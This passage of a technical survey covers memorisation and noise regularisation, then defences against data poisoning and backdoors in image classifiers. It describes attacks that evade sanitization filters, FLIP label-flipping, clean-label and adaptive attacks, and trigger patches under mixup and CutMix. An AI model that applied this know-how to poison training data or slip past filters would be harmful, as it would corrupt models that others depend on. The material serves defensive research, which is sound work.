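Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real and random data. They trained a network from 100 different starting points, for one pass through the data each time. With real data, the network got some images consistently right and others consistently wrong across these runs, which suggests that the easy images share patterns with many others. With random labels or random inputs, the images differed much less in difficulty.

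The researchers also trained networks on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on clean images outside the training set peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. The networks' decision boundaries also became more intricate, so changes too small to see could alter the predictions for more and more images. Networks probably learn shared patterns first because images with a common pattern all move the parameters in the same direction, while random labels move them in different directions.

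Deliberate corruption can hinder memorisation more than it hinders learning real patterns. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, once with the real labels and once with random ones. They tried six regularisation methods at many strengths, including random noise in the inputs and dropout, which randomly switches off a share of a network's computing units at each training step. Dropout, at rates of up to 90%, was the most effective at limiting how many random labels the network fitted while leaving accuracy on the real data about the same. It worked especially well with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes.

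Zhang and colleagues had argued that regularisation of this kind is not the main reason networks do well on new data, since networks with dropout at ordinary settings still fit random labels. This is compatible with the results of Arpit and colleagues, who tuned dropout far more aggressively. They describe its effect as control over the speed of memorisation, so their networks might still fit the random labels if trained for longer. Their experiments also do not show that dropout slows the learning of a backdoor, because random labels have no pattern, whereas poisoned records always pair the same trigger with the same label.

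### Input noise as a penalty on steep slopes

In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) explained mathematically why adding noise to the inputs reduces overfitting. A little random noise has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty to the training error, and the penalty grows with how fast the model's output changes when an input changes.

Take a model with one input x, output f(x) and recorded outcome y. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error:

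E = average of (f(x) − y)²

Now add fresh noise u to x each time the model sees a record. The noise has mean 0 and variance η², and it is unrelated to x and y. Training then minimises

Ẽ = average of (f(x + u) − y)²

If u is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the output at the shifted input by the output, slope and curvature at the original one:

f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + u f′(x) + ½ u² f″(x)

Substituting this into the squared error and dropping powers of u above the second gives

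(f(x) − y)² + 2u (f(x) − y) f′(x) + u² [f′(x)² + (f(x) − y) f″(x)]

The next step is to average over the noise. The middle term disappears because u is zero on average, and u² becomes η²:

Ẽ ≈ E + η² × average of [f′(x)² + (f(x) − y) f″(x)]

The term with the curvature f″ is awkward, because it can be negative. Bishop removes it by averaging over outcomes. Patients with the same x have different outcomes, and without noise the function with the smallest squared error passes through the average outcome at each x. With noise, the best function differs from that average only by an amount proportional to η². So although f(x) − y may be large for a single patient, its average at each x is of order η², and the whole term is of order η⁴, small enough to ignore. (Bishop prints this term with an extra factor of ½, which does not affect his result.) What remains is

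Ẽ ≈ E + η² × average of f′(x)²

When a model has several inputs with independent noise in each, the penalty is the sum of the squared slopes, one for each input. This penalty is a type of Tikhonov regulariser.

The formula explains why noise discourages a model from bending its decision boundary around one mislabelled patient. To predict "injured" for a single healthy 40-year-old and "not injured" for everyone with slightly different readings, the model needs an output that rises and falls steeply within a small range. Noise shifts the patient's readings within that range while the label stays the same, so the narrow peak no longer fits them well. A broad trend across thousands of patients has a gentle slope, so noise increases the model's error only slightly.

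Bishop's argument assumes small noise, a model flexible enough to reach the average outcome, and enough data for the outcomes at each x to average out. With one outcome per patient, f(x) − y doesn't average to zero, and the curvature term may matter. This is a weakness of the theory, because overfitting is mostly a problem of too little data. Minimising the formula with the curvature term still in it can also fail, because a function can push the formula's value down without limit by bending ever more sharply at a point where it misses the outcome. Training with actual noise avoids this, because it minimises an average of squares, which is never negative.

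Even with unlimited data, the penalty and the noise may produce slightly different functions. Suppose y equals x² exactly, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The best function for predicting y from the noisy inputs is about 0.980x² + 0.010, while minimising the penalised error gives about 0.980x² + 0.020. The x² coefficients are nearly equal, but the constant term is about twice as large with the penalty.

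### Why a smaller slope can predict better

For a linear model the result is exact, because a straight line has no curvature. If f(x) = bx, the slope is b everywhere and the penalty is η²b². Least squares with a penalty on the squared weights is ridge regression, a standard method that statisticians use without adding noise. In the earlier example, where y equals 2x plus random variation and x has variance 1, adding noise with variance 0.25 to x amounts to minimising (b − 2)² + 0.25b². The minimum is at b = 1.6, the same slope the hospital got from its inaccurate instruments.

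However, a developer who adds noise to accurate readings will later apply the model to accurate readings, for which a slope of 1.6 is too low. The noise can still help when there are few records. Suppose the outcome's own random variation has variance 9. With n records whose squared x values average 1, the least-squares slope is right on average, but its variance across samples is 9/n. The penalty multiplies the estimate by 1/1.25 = 0.8. This adds a squared error of (0.2 × 2)² = 0.16, whatever the value of n, but reduces the variance to 0.64 × 9/n.

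| Records | Squared error without noise | Squared error with noise of variance 0.25 | Best noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.225 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.0225 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.17 | 0.00225 |

The table shows the error in predictions for new patients, excluding the outcome's own variation. The noise reduces this error with ten records, because the fitted slope then depends heavily on chance, but more than doubles it with 100. The best amount of noise is inversely proportional to the number of records, and no amount helps much when data are plentiful.

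### Deleting features during training

Developers can also make training data incomplete on purpose. The simplest method sets each feature to zero with probability q and divides the remaining values by 1 − q, so each feature keeps the same average. Researchers call this blankout noise or dropout. In neural networks, developers often apply it to the hidden units as well as the inputs.

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, worked out what happens if a model trains on infinitely many corrupted copies of every record. For many models nobody has to create the copies, because a formula gives the average loss over all of them. With a linear model and squared error, it needs only the mean and variance of each corrupted feature. If the corruption leaves the means unchanged and affects each feature independently, the average loss is

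ordinary error + Σ (weight of feature d)² × (variance that the corruption adds to feature d)

Any such noise therefore leads to ridge regression if its variance is the same for every record and feature, whatever its distribution. Blankout noise adds a variance of q/(1 − q) times the feature's squared value, so it penalises features with large values more heavily. In the example with a slope of 2, deleting x a fifth of the time makes this factor 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the slope is again 1.6.

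For yes-or-no outcomes, van der Maaten and colleagues give an approximation in which the penalty also depends on the predicted probability. If the model predicts a probability p of injury for a patient, the penalty for that record is proportional to p(1 − p). For the same disturbance of the model's score, the penalty is about 25 times as strong at 50% as at 99%, so large weights add less to the penalty when they lead to confident predictions.

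Van der Maaten and colleagues tested the method on Amazon product reviews, using the words in each review to classify it as positive or negative. Each of the four datasets had about 2,000 training reviews and 20,000 possible words, which makes overfitting easy. The method reduced test error by up to 22% compared with ridge-style regularisation alone, and it did best when it deleted 80% to 90% of the words. They suggest that such high rates work because few words in a review express an opinion, so a model has to avoid relying on the many irrelevant ones. When they also allowed an additional ridge penalty, the best amount was often zero.

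Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, extended the method to support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. To compare the formula with actual copies, they also trained ordinary support vector machines on between 1 and 256 corrupted copies of each book review. The error fell as the number of copies grew, and the formula, which is equivalent to using infinitely many copies, gave the lowest error. On CIFAR-10, deleting 20% of the image features during training lowered the error from 32.2% to 29.1%.

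### When features vanish after training

A model trained with some features missing may also cope better when features are missing later. In 2006, Globerson and Roweis described features that are present in training but missing in use as a "nightmare at test time". For example, a search engine might run out of time to compute a feature.

In the earlier example of a broken instrument, a model trained on complete data ignores the correlated feature z, so losing x raises its squared error from 0 to 4. If developers instead replace x with 0 in a random half of the training records, least squares gives x a weight of 1.56 and z a weight of 0.73. The error without x falls from 4 to 2.78, but the error with x rises from 0 to 0.34. If x is missing half the time, the average error falls from 2 to 1.56. Filling the gaps by regression would lower the average further, to 1.28, but it needs software that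 can tell which values are missing.

van der Maaten and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 784 pixels in each. They trained linear classifiers on the full images and then set a random share of the pixels in the test images to zero. With half of the pixels deleted, training with blankout noise improved performance by 40%, 47% or 60%, depending on the loss function. In the same kind of test by Chen and colleagues, support vector machines with dropout consistently beat ordinary ones once the share of deleted pixels exceeded 10%. Their advantage over other methods was clearest when more than half of the pixels were gone. For models with a layer of learned features, the benefit of dropout became consistent above 20%.

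These gains depend on developers knowing roughly how much data will be missing. Both groups chose the strength of the training noise separately for each share of deleted pixels, using validation images with the same share missing. A hospital that prepares its model for a few missing values might gain much less if half the values turn out to be missing.

The test deletions were also random and followed the same rule as the training noise, which favoured the classifiers that van der Maaten and colleagues had trained on random gaps. The best of these beat FDROP at every level of deletion. Globerson and Roweis built FDROP for the worst case, in which an opponent removes the most damaging features. Van der Maaten and colleagues conclude that it is better to prepare for the average case in this setting, and they consider worst-case deletion much rarer in practice. But the comparison did not test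 an attacker who picks the pixels, which is the threat FDROP addresses.

### Too much corruption, or the wrong kind

Too much corruption causes underfitting, in which a model misses real patterns as well as accidental ones. On the Amazon reviews, the error rose sharply when more than 90% of the words were deleted. When Chen and colleagues predicted hotel ratings from review text, dropout worked best at rates between 10% and 50% and stopped helping above 80%. The right amount of corruption depends on how many features carry the same information. A review may contain several words of praise, so one often remains after most of the words are deleted, but deleting the only entry for blood thinners from a patient's record removes that information entirely.

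The type of noise also matters. One alternative to deleting features is Poisson noise, which replaces each count with a random one whose average is the original count. Van der Maaten and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, using counts of typical image patches as features.

| Training noise | Error with quadratic loss | Error with exponential loss | Error with logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
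| None | 32.6% | 39.7% | 32.5% |
| Poisson | 29.1% | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| Blankout | 32.3% | 37.9% | 29.4% |

Deleting features barely helped with the quadratic loss, and Poisson noise barely helped with the exponential loss. Poisson noise can also be a poor choice for data with extreme values because its variance equals the count, so the largest counts get the most noise.

Noise that resembles real errors does not necessarily work better. In another experiment, van der Maaten and colleagues trained classifiers to find the boundaries of certain regions in DNA. Randomly deleting letters from the sequence reduced the error by about 15%, and deletion rates between 15% and 40% worked best. Randomly replacing letters, which imitates the mistakes of sequencing machines, brought no improvement. The researchers think their imitation was too simple, because real machines confuse some pairs of letters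 more often than others.

All these methods rely on the label staying correct after the corruption. Deleting a few words rarely changes a document's topic, but deleting the entry for a patient's alertness could make a badly injured patient look healthy. The model would then learn from a record whose features no longer match its label.

Random deletion can also obscure the information in gaps that were already there. Among the 1,000 emergency patients in the earlier example, the risk of brain injury was 40% when the medication field was blank and 4.7% when it was filled in. If developers blank half of the filled-in fields, they add 425 patients, 20 of them injured, to the 150 whose fields were already blank. The risk among patients with a blank field falls to 80/575, or 14%. A model trained on this data would underestimate the danger to a patient whose field is blank because they cannot say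 which medicines they take. Developers can avoid this by marking their own deletions differently from the original gaps.

### Where networks store random labels

A network can still memorise when its training images are altered, but the alterations can change which part of the network does so. Anagnostidis and colleagues trained networks on completely random labels while randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blending the images. The networks still fitted every label of the unaltered training images. To find out what else the networks had learned, the researchers took the output of each network's main part, before its last layers, and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar output.

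The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18, a common image network with 18 layers, with this procedure. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are image collections with 100 and 200 kinds of object, respectively.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Random labels, altered images | 76.2% | 42.7% | 33.4% |
| True labels | 83.6% | 50.5% | 38.3% |
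| True labels, altered images | 91.3% | 68.2% | 46.6% |

Training on random labels with unaltered images destroyed most of the useful structure that even an untrained network has. When the images were altered, the main part of the network learned to recognise objects, and only the last layers fitted the random labels. The network's own answers were still worthless because they came from those last layers. Training on altered images also took much longer, with no visible progress for 3,000 passes through the data.

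Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the reduction in overfitting to a limit on how much a network can memorise. Their network could memorise a random label for each of 50,000 images, but when they gave every altered version of each image its own random label, it could not fit them all within the training time once there were enough versions. When all versions of an image share a label, the network can fit them more easily by treating them as the same image, which requires it to ignore cropping and colour and respond to the object.

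A further experiment supports this explanation. It paired each of 1,000 images with 50 different photographs of the same kind of object instead of altered versions. With true labels, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 69.7% for altered versions, but with random labels it was only 12.4%, compared with 54.7%. Different photographs of cats have too little in common for the network to treat them as one image, so it went back to memorising them one by one.

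More recent work suggests that networks trained on partly random labels retain useful information even when the images are unaltered. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks this way, without dropout or other explicit regularisation, and then built a simple classifier from each layer's outputs. For each label, the classifier finds the main directions in which the outputs vary, and it assigns a new image to the label whose directions fit best. Although it used the same corrupted labels as the network, in all but one case it was clearly more accurate on clean test images for at least one layer. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was up to 119% higher than the network's own, or more than double.

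In a follow-up paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) tracked this hidden ability during training. In most networks, it rose together with the network's own test accuracy and peaked early, as the results of Arpit and colleagues would suggest. Afterwards, the network's accuracy fell steeply, while the hidden ability in the best layers usually fell less. They also replaced the final layer's weights with values calculated from the layer before it, which in many cases made the network more accurate without further training. This did not work well for ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested, and at low levels of label noise it made that network worse.

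Not all of the hidden ability comes from training. The classifiers did much better than chance on untrained networks with random parameters. For some early layers of ResNet-18 at high levels of label noise, they even beat the network's own best accuracy during training. Those layers have 16,384 outputs and may pass on much of the original image, in which case the classifiers are using information that was already in the pixels.

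## Do methods for learning from mislabelled data also resist poisoned data?

Networks trained on partly random labels tend to learn real patterns before they memorise the errors, and one family of methods for mislabelled data relies on this order. A second family estimates how often labels are wrong, and a third looks for records that pull the model away from the rest of the data. Each family depends on an assumption about the errors that an attacker has good reason to violate.

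### Correcting the loss with estimated flip rates

Loss correction uses the table T, whose entries Tᵢⱼ give the chance that true label i becomes recorded label j. If a model gives true label i the probability pᵢ, then the record carries label j with probability

qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ

Training compares q with the recorded labels, so the p that fits best describes the true labels. In the earlier example with 20% of labels flipped, this correction turns the 74% risk in the data back into the true 90%, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.

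Developers can estimate T by having experts recheck a sample of labels. The correction assumes that all cases with the same true label are equally likely to be mislabelled, and a backdoor breaks this assumption. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 training patients are injured. An attacker relabels 50 of them "not injured" and adds an admission code to their records that no other record contains. Now 5% of injured patients have the wrong label, so the correction divides every estimated probability of injury by 0.95. Among patients with the code, the recorded injury rate is 0, and 0/0.95 is 0, so the backdoor survives. The experts would probably not notice the code, because a random sample of 200 records would contain only one of the 50 on average.

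### Keeping the examples with small loss

Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is smallest, and the other network learns from those. The share they discard rises early in training until it matches the estimated share of wrong labels. Exchanging examples makes each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

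Keeping only small-loss examples works if wrong labels are hard to learn. Random errors usually are, but a backdoor's fixed link between trigger and label is easy to learn. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine published attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images. In every case, the loss on the poisoned images fell faster during the first few passes through the data, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes. The networks also learned the more successful attacks faster. A small-loss filter would therefore tend to keep the poison and discard difficult clean images.

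Discarding the examples with the smallest loss doesn't work well either. Some poisoned images keep a high loss even when the average for poisoned images is low, and two of the attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 passes through the training data, many clean images have a low loss too.

Li and colleagues therefore built a two-stage procedure, ABL. During the first 20 of 100 passes, training raises an example's loss whenever it falls below 0.5. This keeps the loss on clean images near 0.5, but the loss on backdoored images falls too fast to be held there. ABL then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, it raises the loss on those images and lowers it on all the others. This breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, even though most of the poisoned images are still in the data.

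Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean images averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.6% without a defence. Some of the improvement may come from data augmentation, which the researchers used with the defences but not in the undefended runs. ABL was weakest against the CBA attack, which still succeeded 30% of the time. It was also less effective against Blend, which mixes another image into the background, perhaps because clean photographs can contain similar patterns. When the researchers poisoned 70% of the training set, two of the four attacks they tried still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

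*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes HARVEY, a newer defence that also learns the backdoor in order to remove it. Most of its tests also used data with 10% of the images poisoned. Real attackers may need to poison far less, since Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks succeeded almost every time with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

### Why outliers are harder to find in many dimensions

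Robust estimation assumes that bad records are a minority and that the clean data contain few extreme values, but it doesn't require a model of how the errors arose. The numbers 1 to 9 have a mean and median of 5. Replacing the 9 with 900 raises the mean to 104, but the median stays at 5. Dropping the smallest and largest values before averaging also gives 5. A trimmed loss applies the same idea to training by ignoring a fixed share of the records, chosen because the model fits them worst.

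*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that these remedies become weaker as the number of features grows. Consider records with 10,000 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If 1% of the records have huge values in every feature, the median of each feature moves by only about 0.013. But the total error grows with the square root of the number of features, so the estimated centre ends up 0.013 × √10,000 = 1.3 units from the true one.

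Removing distant records first does not solve this. A clean record typically lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the centre, because it deviates a little in each of its 10,000 features. If the bad 1% all lie 100 units away in the same direction, their distance doesn't set them apart, but together they move the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) uses distance only for a first round of pruning, with a cutoff that rises with the number of features.

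The bad records do stand out as a group. In the example, they raise the variance along their shared direction from 1 to about 100. More generally, if a share α of the records moves the average by s, those records must lie about s/α from the rest on average. This adds roughly α × (s/α)² = s²/α to the variance in that direction. If the bad records add no more than 1 to the variance in any direction, they can have moved the average by at most about √α, however many features there are. For 1% of bad records, that is 0.1. A filter can therefore find the direction with the largest variance, discard the most extreme records along it, and repeat until no direction has unusually high variance.

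*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to training. It first trains a model on all the data, then calculates each record's gradient, which describes how strongly and in which direction that record pulls on the model's parameters. Records that distort the model must pull hard in a common direction, so Sever removes the most extreme records along the direction in which the gradients vary most, then trains again.

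The theorem behind Sever covers an attacker who inspects the data and replaces a share α of the records. With probability at least 9/10, Sever finds parameters at which the average gradient of the clean data has size at most of order σ√α, plus any error from imperfect training. Here σ limits how much the gradients of clean records vary. The bound does not depend on the number of features. For convex problems such as linear regression, a small average gradient means that the loss on clean data is close to the lowest possible. The theorem gives no such assurance for neural networks, because their average gradient can also be small at poor parameters.

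The theorem also doesn't cover triggers, because it limits only the average loss on clean data, where a backdoored model can do well. Some harm is unavoidable even for ordinary errors. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no method can reduce the error in an estimated average below a constant multiple of α, no matter how many records it has.

### Filters against an attacker who expects them

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five simpler filters. One removes records far from the average of their class, and another does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. The other three remove, respectively, records far from their nearest neighbours, records that a model fits badly, and records outside the main directions of variation. Each filter discarded 5% of each class before they trained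 a linear classifier on the rest.

None of the older attacks tested got past these filters, but attacks designed with the filters in mind did. Even against the most effective of the five filters, adding poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a spam detector trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%.

The filters failed because they check records one at a time, while the attacker had chosen the poisoned records together. Koh and colleagues note that anomaly detectors are well suited to errors that arise independently, such as natural noise. Poisoned records may change the model so that it fits them well, which also undermines trimmed losses.

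Some datasets were more vulnerable than others. One attack with 3% poison raised the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish, but had almost no effect on handwritten 1s and 7s. Earlier work had shown that the two class-average filters together protect the digit data from any attack with a small share of poison. Koh and colleagues suggest that the emails and reviews are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but leave the question open.

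The attacker had several advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the victim's training method. When the victim used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected, the filter for badly fitted records greatly reduced the damage. The attacks stayed effective against the other filters.

Stronger regularisation generally made the spam detector more vulnerable to poisoning when the only defence was a filter that removed records far from their class average. A heavily regularised model is less able to fit both the clean records and the poison, so it makes more mistakes on the clean ones. Koh and colleagues conclude that their attacks do not exploit overfitting. A technique that reduces overfitting can therefore leave a model more vulnerable to poisoning.

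Sever did better than simpler filters against attacks from this line of work. With 1% poison in the Enron data, Diakonikolas and colleagues reported an error of 7.4% with Sever, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% with the alternatives and 3% on clean data. In a drug-design dataset with 10% bad records, the squared error was 1.42 with Sever, 1.51 to 2.33 with the alternatives, and 1.23 on clean data. Koh and colleagues called for attacks aimed at Sever.

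In principle, 3% poison need not do much damage. Suppose a learner could find the model with the fewest mistakes on the whole training set, of which a share α is poisoned. Its error rate on the clean training records would be at most α/(1 − α) higher than that of the best model for those records, or about 3 percentage points when α is 3%. This is because the best clean model makes at most one extra mistake per poisoned record, and the learner's model makes no more mistakes in total. On Enron, the actual increase was 21 points. Finding the model with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general, so practical methods minimise a smoother loss. That loss can grow without limit, which gives a few records a large influence.

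### Label checks against an attack on labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tests label-cleaning methods directly on a backdoor. The backdoor was created with FLIP, a published attack that changes labels but not the training images. After FLIP changed 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a network classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer. In a second version of the attack, it classified 94.7% of dog images with the trigger as cats.

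Here the wrong labels tended to have a higher loss than the correct ones in the trained network, the opposite of what Li and colleagues saw early in training. FLIP's training images contain no trigger, which probably makes the wrong labels harder to fit. But filtering by loss to catch 90% of the wrong labels would also have discarded 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393, more than half of the dataset, in the dog attack.

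Filters often do badly because they rely on a network that has already learned the wrong labels. Dey and Islam demonstrated this with a simple check that compares each image's label with the labels of its most similar images. In the dog attack, the check's AUROC was 0.546, barely better than guessing, when they measured similarity with the poisoned network's features. It was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen the labels. It was 0.995 with features from the same type of network as the poisoned one but trained on correct labels, which a real defender would not have.

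The table shows attack success rates after the researchers removed suspicious images and trained a new network on the rest. Confident Learning, a standard tool for finding label errors, compares each label with the predictions of a model not trained on that example. The class-average check compares each image with the average image of every class. These two methods and the check on similar images used DINOv2 features. SPECTRE, which draws on robust statistics, used the poisoned network's features.

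| Method | Images removed (truck / dog attack) | Success of truck attack | Success of dog attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident Learning | 2,981 / 2,728 | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Similar images | 2,981 / 2,728 | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Class average | 2,981 / 2,728 | 0.2% | 24.3% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 / 10,000 | 1.0% | 51.3% |

Even a network trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of the dog images containing the trigger as cats, so an attack success rate of zero is not a realistic target in that experiment.

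A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. In the dog attack, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average check (0.959 compared with 0.951), but the attack succeeded more than twice as often after Confident Learning was used. AUROC measures how well a method ranks all 50,000 images, whereas the defender deletes only the few thousand ranked most suspicious.

Dey and Islam also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the check and flipped only labels that it would not rate as suspicious. The class-average check then caught just 1.4% of the flips in the dog attack. But avoiding detection weakened the attack, which succeeded less than 30% of the time even without a defence, and 24.2% of the time after the check had removed 5% of the data. The ordinary attack did about as well against the same check. A stronger attacker might do better, because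 this one could choose which labels to flip but not what to change them to.

These results cover one image collection, one type of network and one trigger. DINOv2 features alone can classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the same checks might fail on medical scans or other unfamiliar images. The experiments tested only data deletion, not loss correction, relabelling or robust losses.

Checking labels also works only if the attacker has changed them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that clean-label attacks defeat both simple label checks and basic outlier filters.

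### What trusted data adds

A set of verified records gives the defender a reference that the attacker has not touched. One early defence trains a model on the verified records, adds a single new record, and rejects that record if the model changes too much. Another measures how far each new record is from the nearest verified records.

Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone. They considered it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without also rejecting good records that differ from it. A clean-label attack may also get past the people who verify the trusted set. Recent defences still depend on such data. *SAGE* (2026) cleans poisoned data by comparing it with verified examples. When *NT-ML* (2025) tests defences that need an extra clean dataset, it uses 1% to 10% of the training data.

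### Correct records that look wrong

Filters also discard good data. In the truck attack, Dey and Islam found that SPECTRE had to remove 8,555 correctly labelled images to catch 90% of the wrong labels, while the class-average check had to remove 69. In the dog attack, the class-average check had to remove 2,082 to catch 90%, and SPECTRE never caught that many, even when it deleted half of every class.

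These losses may fall mainly on unusual cases. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare blood disorder that puts their readings far from everyone else's. A filter that discards the most distant 5% of records removes 500, which could easily include all 50 of these patients. The model would then have no examples of the disorder, even though their records were all correct. Small-loss selection carries a similar risk, because a model takes longer to learn rare patterns.

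Rare examples can also be the most valuable ones. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) estimates how much each training example contributes to a network's predictions. In a task that involved telling pets from deer, the data contained fewer cats than dogs, and the cat images were more informative on average. The count of discarded images in Dey and Islam's comparison does not show how many were rare examples like these.

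Developers can reduce the loss by using filter scores to choose which records a person inspects, as the 2025 survey suggests for Confident Learning. A doctor could recognise that the 50 unusual patients are genuine, but would have to read all 500 flagged records to find them. A reviewer who sees only plausible labels would still miss a clean-label attack.

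## Does randomly altering training images stop poisoning?

Developers who cannot identify poisoned images can randomly alter every training image, which may defeat attacks that depend on exact pixels. Many developers already do this to reduce overfitting, so the added protection would take little extra work. Experiments have found that these alterations can greatly reduce attack success, but also that some attacks work despite them and others work better because of them.

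### Mixup, cutout, CutMix and MaxUp

Mixup blends two training images and their labels. If x₁ and x₂ are the images, y₁ and y₂ their labels, and λ a random number between 0 and 1, the network trains on

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ with the label y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, mixup overlays an image of a truck and one of a deer and labels the result "70% truck, 30% deer". Four-way mixup blends four images in the same way.

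Cutout blacks out a random box in an image and keeps the label. CutMix fills the box with the same region of another image and splits the label in proportion to area. If λ is the share of the original image that remains, the sides of the box are √(1 − λ) times those of the image. With λ = 0.75, the box in a 32 × 32 image measures 16 × 16 and covers a quarter of it. If the box shows part of a truck and the rest shows a deer, the label is 75% deer and 25% truck. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image, for instance with different cutouts, and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

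### How the alterations could damage poison

CutMix can separate a trigger from the label the attacker wants to attach to it. Suppose the trigger is a 4 × 4 patch at a random position in a 32 × 32 picture of a truck. If CutMix pastes a 16 × 16 box from that picture into another, the box contains the whole patch only about 20% of the time, but it always makes "truck" a quarter of the new picture's label. The network therefore trains on many pieces of truck without a trigger, so it has to learn what trucks look like.

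*DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) suggests that mixing images may also dilute the poison. If 1% of the images contain poison and mixup blends four at a time, about 4% of the blends contain some poison, but at roughly a quarter of its original strength. A change of 16 brightness levels out of 255 would shrink to about 4.

Targeted poisoning often bends the decision boundary into a small pocket around one image, much as overfitting bends it around a single mislabelled record. Mixup may also help because it trains the network to change its answer gradually along the straight line between any two images, which leaves little room for such pockets. This idea was the main motivation for the first experiments by Borgnia and colleagues in 2020.

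### Experiments with visible patches

In those experiments, Borgnia and colleagues added a 4 × 4 patch to CIFAR-10 training images of one class, the target class, and trained ResNet-18 on the dataset. They then added the patch to test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. In 2021, they repeated the experiment with more runs and added two filters for comparison. Spectral signatures removes images that stand out along the main direction of variation in the network's features, and activation clustering looks for groups of suspicious images within each class.

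| Year and runs | Defence | Attack success, whole class patched | Accuracy | Attack success, 10% of class patched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 4 runs | None | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| | Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| | CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |
| 2021, 20 runs | None | 98.3% | 85.0% | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| | Mixup | 99.8% | 85.3% | 23.9% | 94.4% |
| | CutMix | 14.1% | 94.2% | 7.0% | 95.1% |
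| | Spectral signatures | not applicable | not applicable | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| | Activation clustering | not applicable | not applicable | 44.0% | 89.4% |

Mixup had no effect on the poisoning when every image of the target class had the patch. A blend that is 70% truck shows the patch at 70% strength, so the patch's strength still exactly predicts the truck's share of the label. Under CutMix, the patch's strength no longer predicts that share.

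Most of the nine-point rise in accuracy with CutMix, which the 2020 abstract presents as an added benefit, came from undoing damage from the poisoning. A network that learns to recognise the patch instead of the truck fails on clean trucks, and failing on one of ten classes lowers accuracy by up to 10 points. When only 10% of the class was patched, CutMix raised accuracy by about one point.

Neither paper explains why CutMix did so much better in 2021, but the most likely reason is chance. The 20 runs used different pairs of classes, and the network may confuse some pairs more easily than others, so an average over four runs can be far from the true figure. With 10% of the class patched and no defense, the attack's success rate also fell, from 57% in the earlier paper to 46% in the later one, and CutMix played no part in that change.

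The filters hardly reduced attack success and lowered accuracy by two to five points. They cannot work when every image in a class has the patch, because no clean images of that class remain.

Patching correctly labelled images is a weak attack, however. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) exceeded 50% success for only one CIFAR-10 class, even when they patched a quarter of the images in the class. They strengthened the attack by first altering the images to make them hard to classify, which made the network more likely to rely on the trigger. In the 2021 tests, CutMix reduced the stronger attack's success rate from 65% to 15%, and mixup reduced it to 25%.

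CutMix also reduced the success of a hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 10%. In that attack, small changes to the training images make the network respond to a patch that appears only at inference. Dilution or a smoother decision boundary probably explains the result, because the training data contained no patch for CutMix to cut apart.

### Targeted poisoning and a prepared attacker

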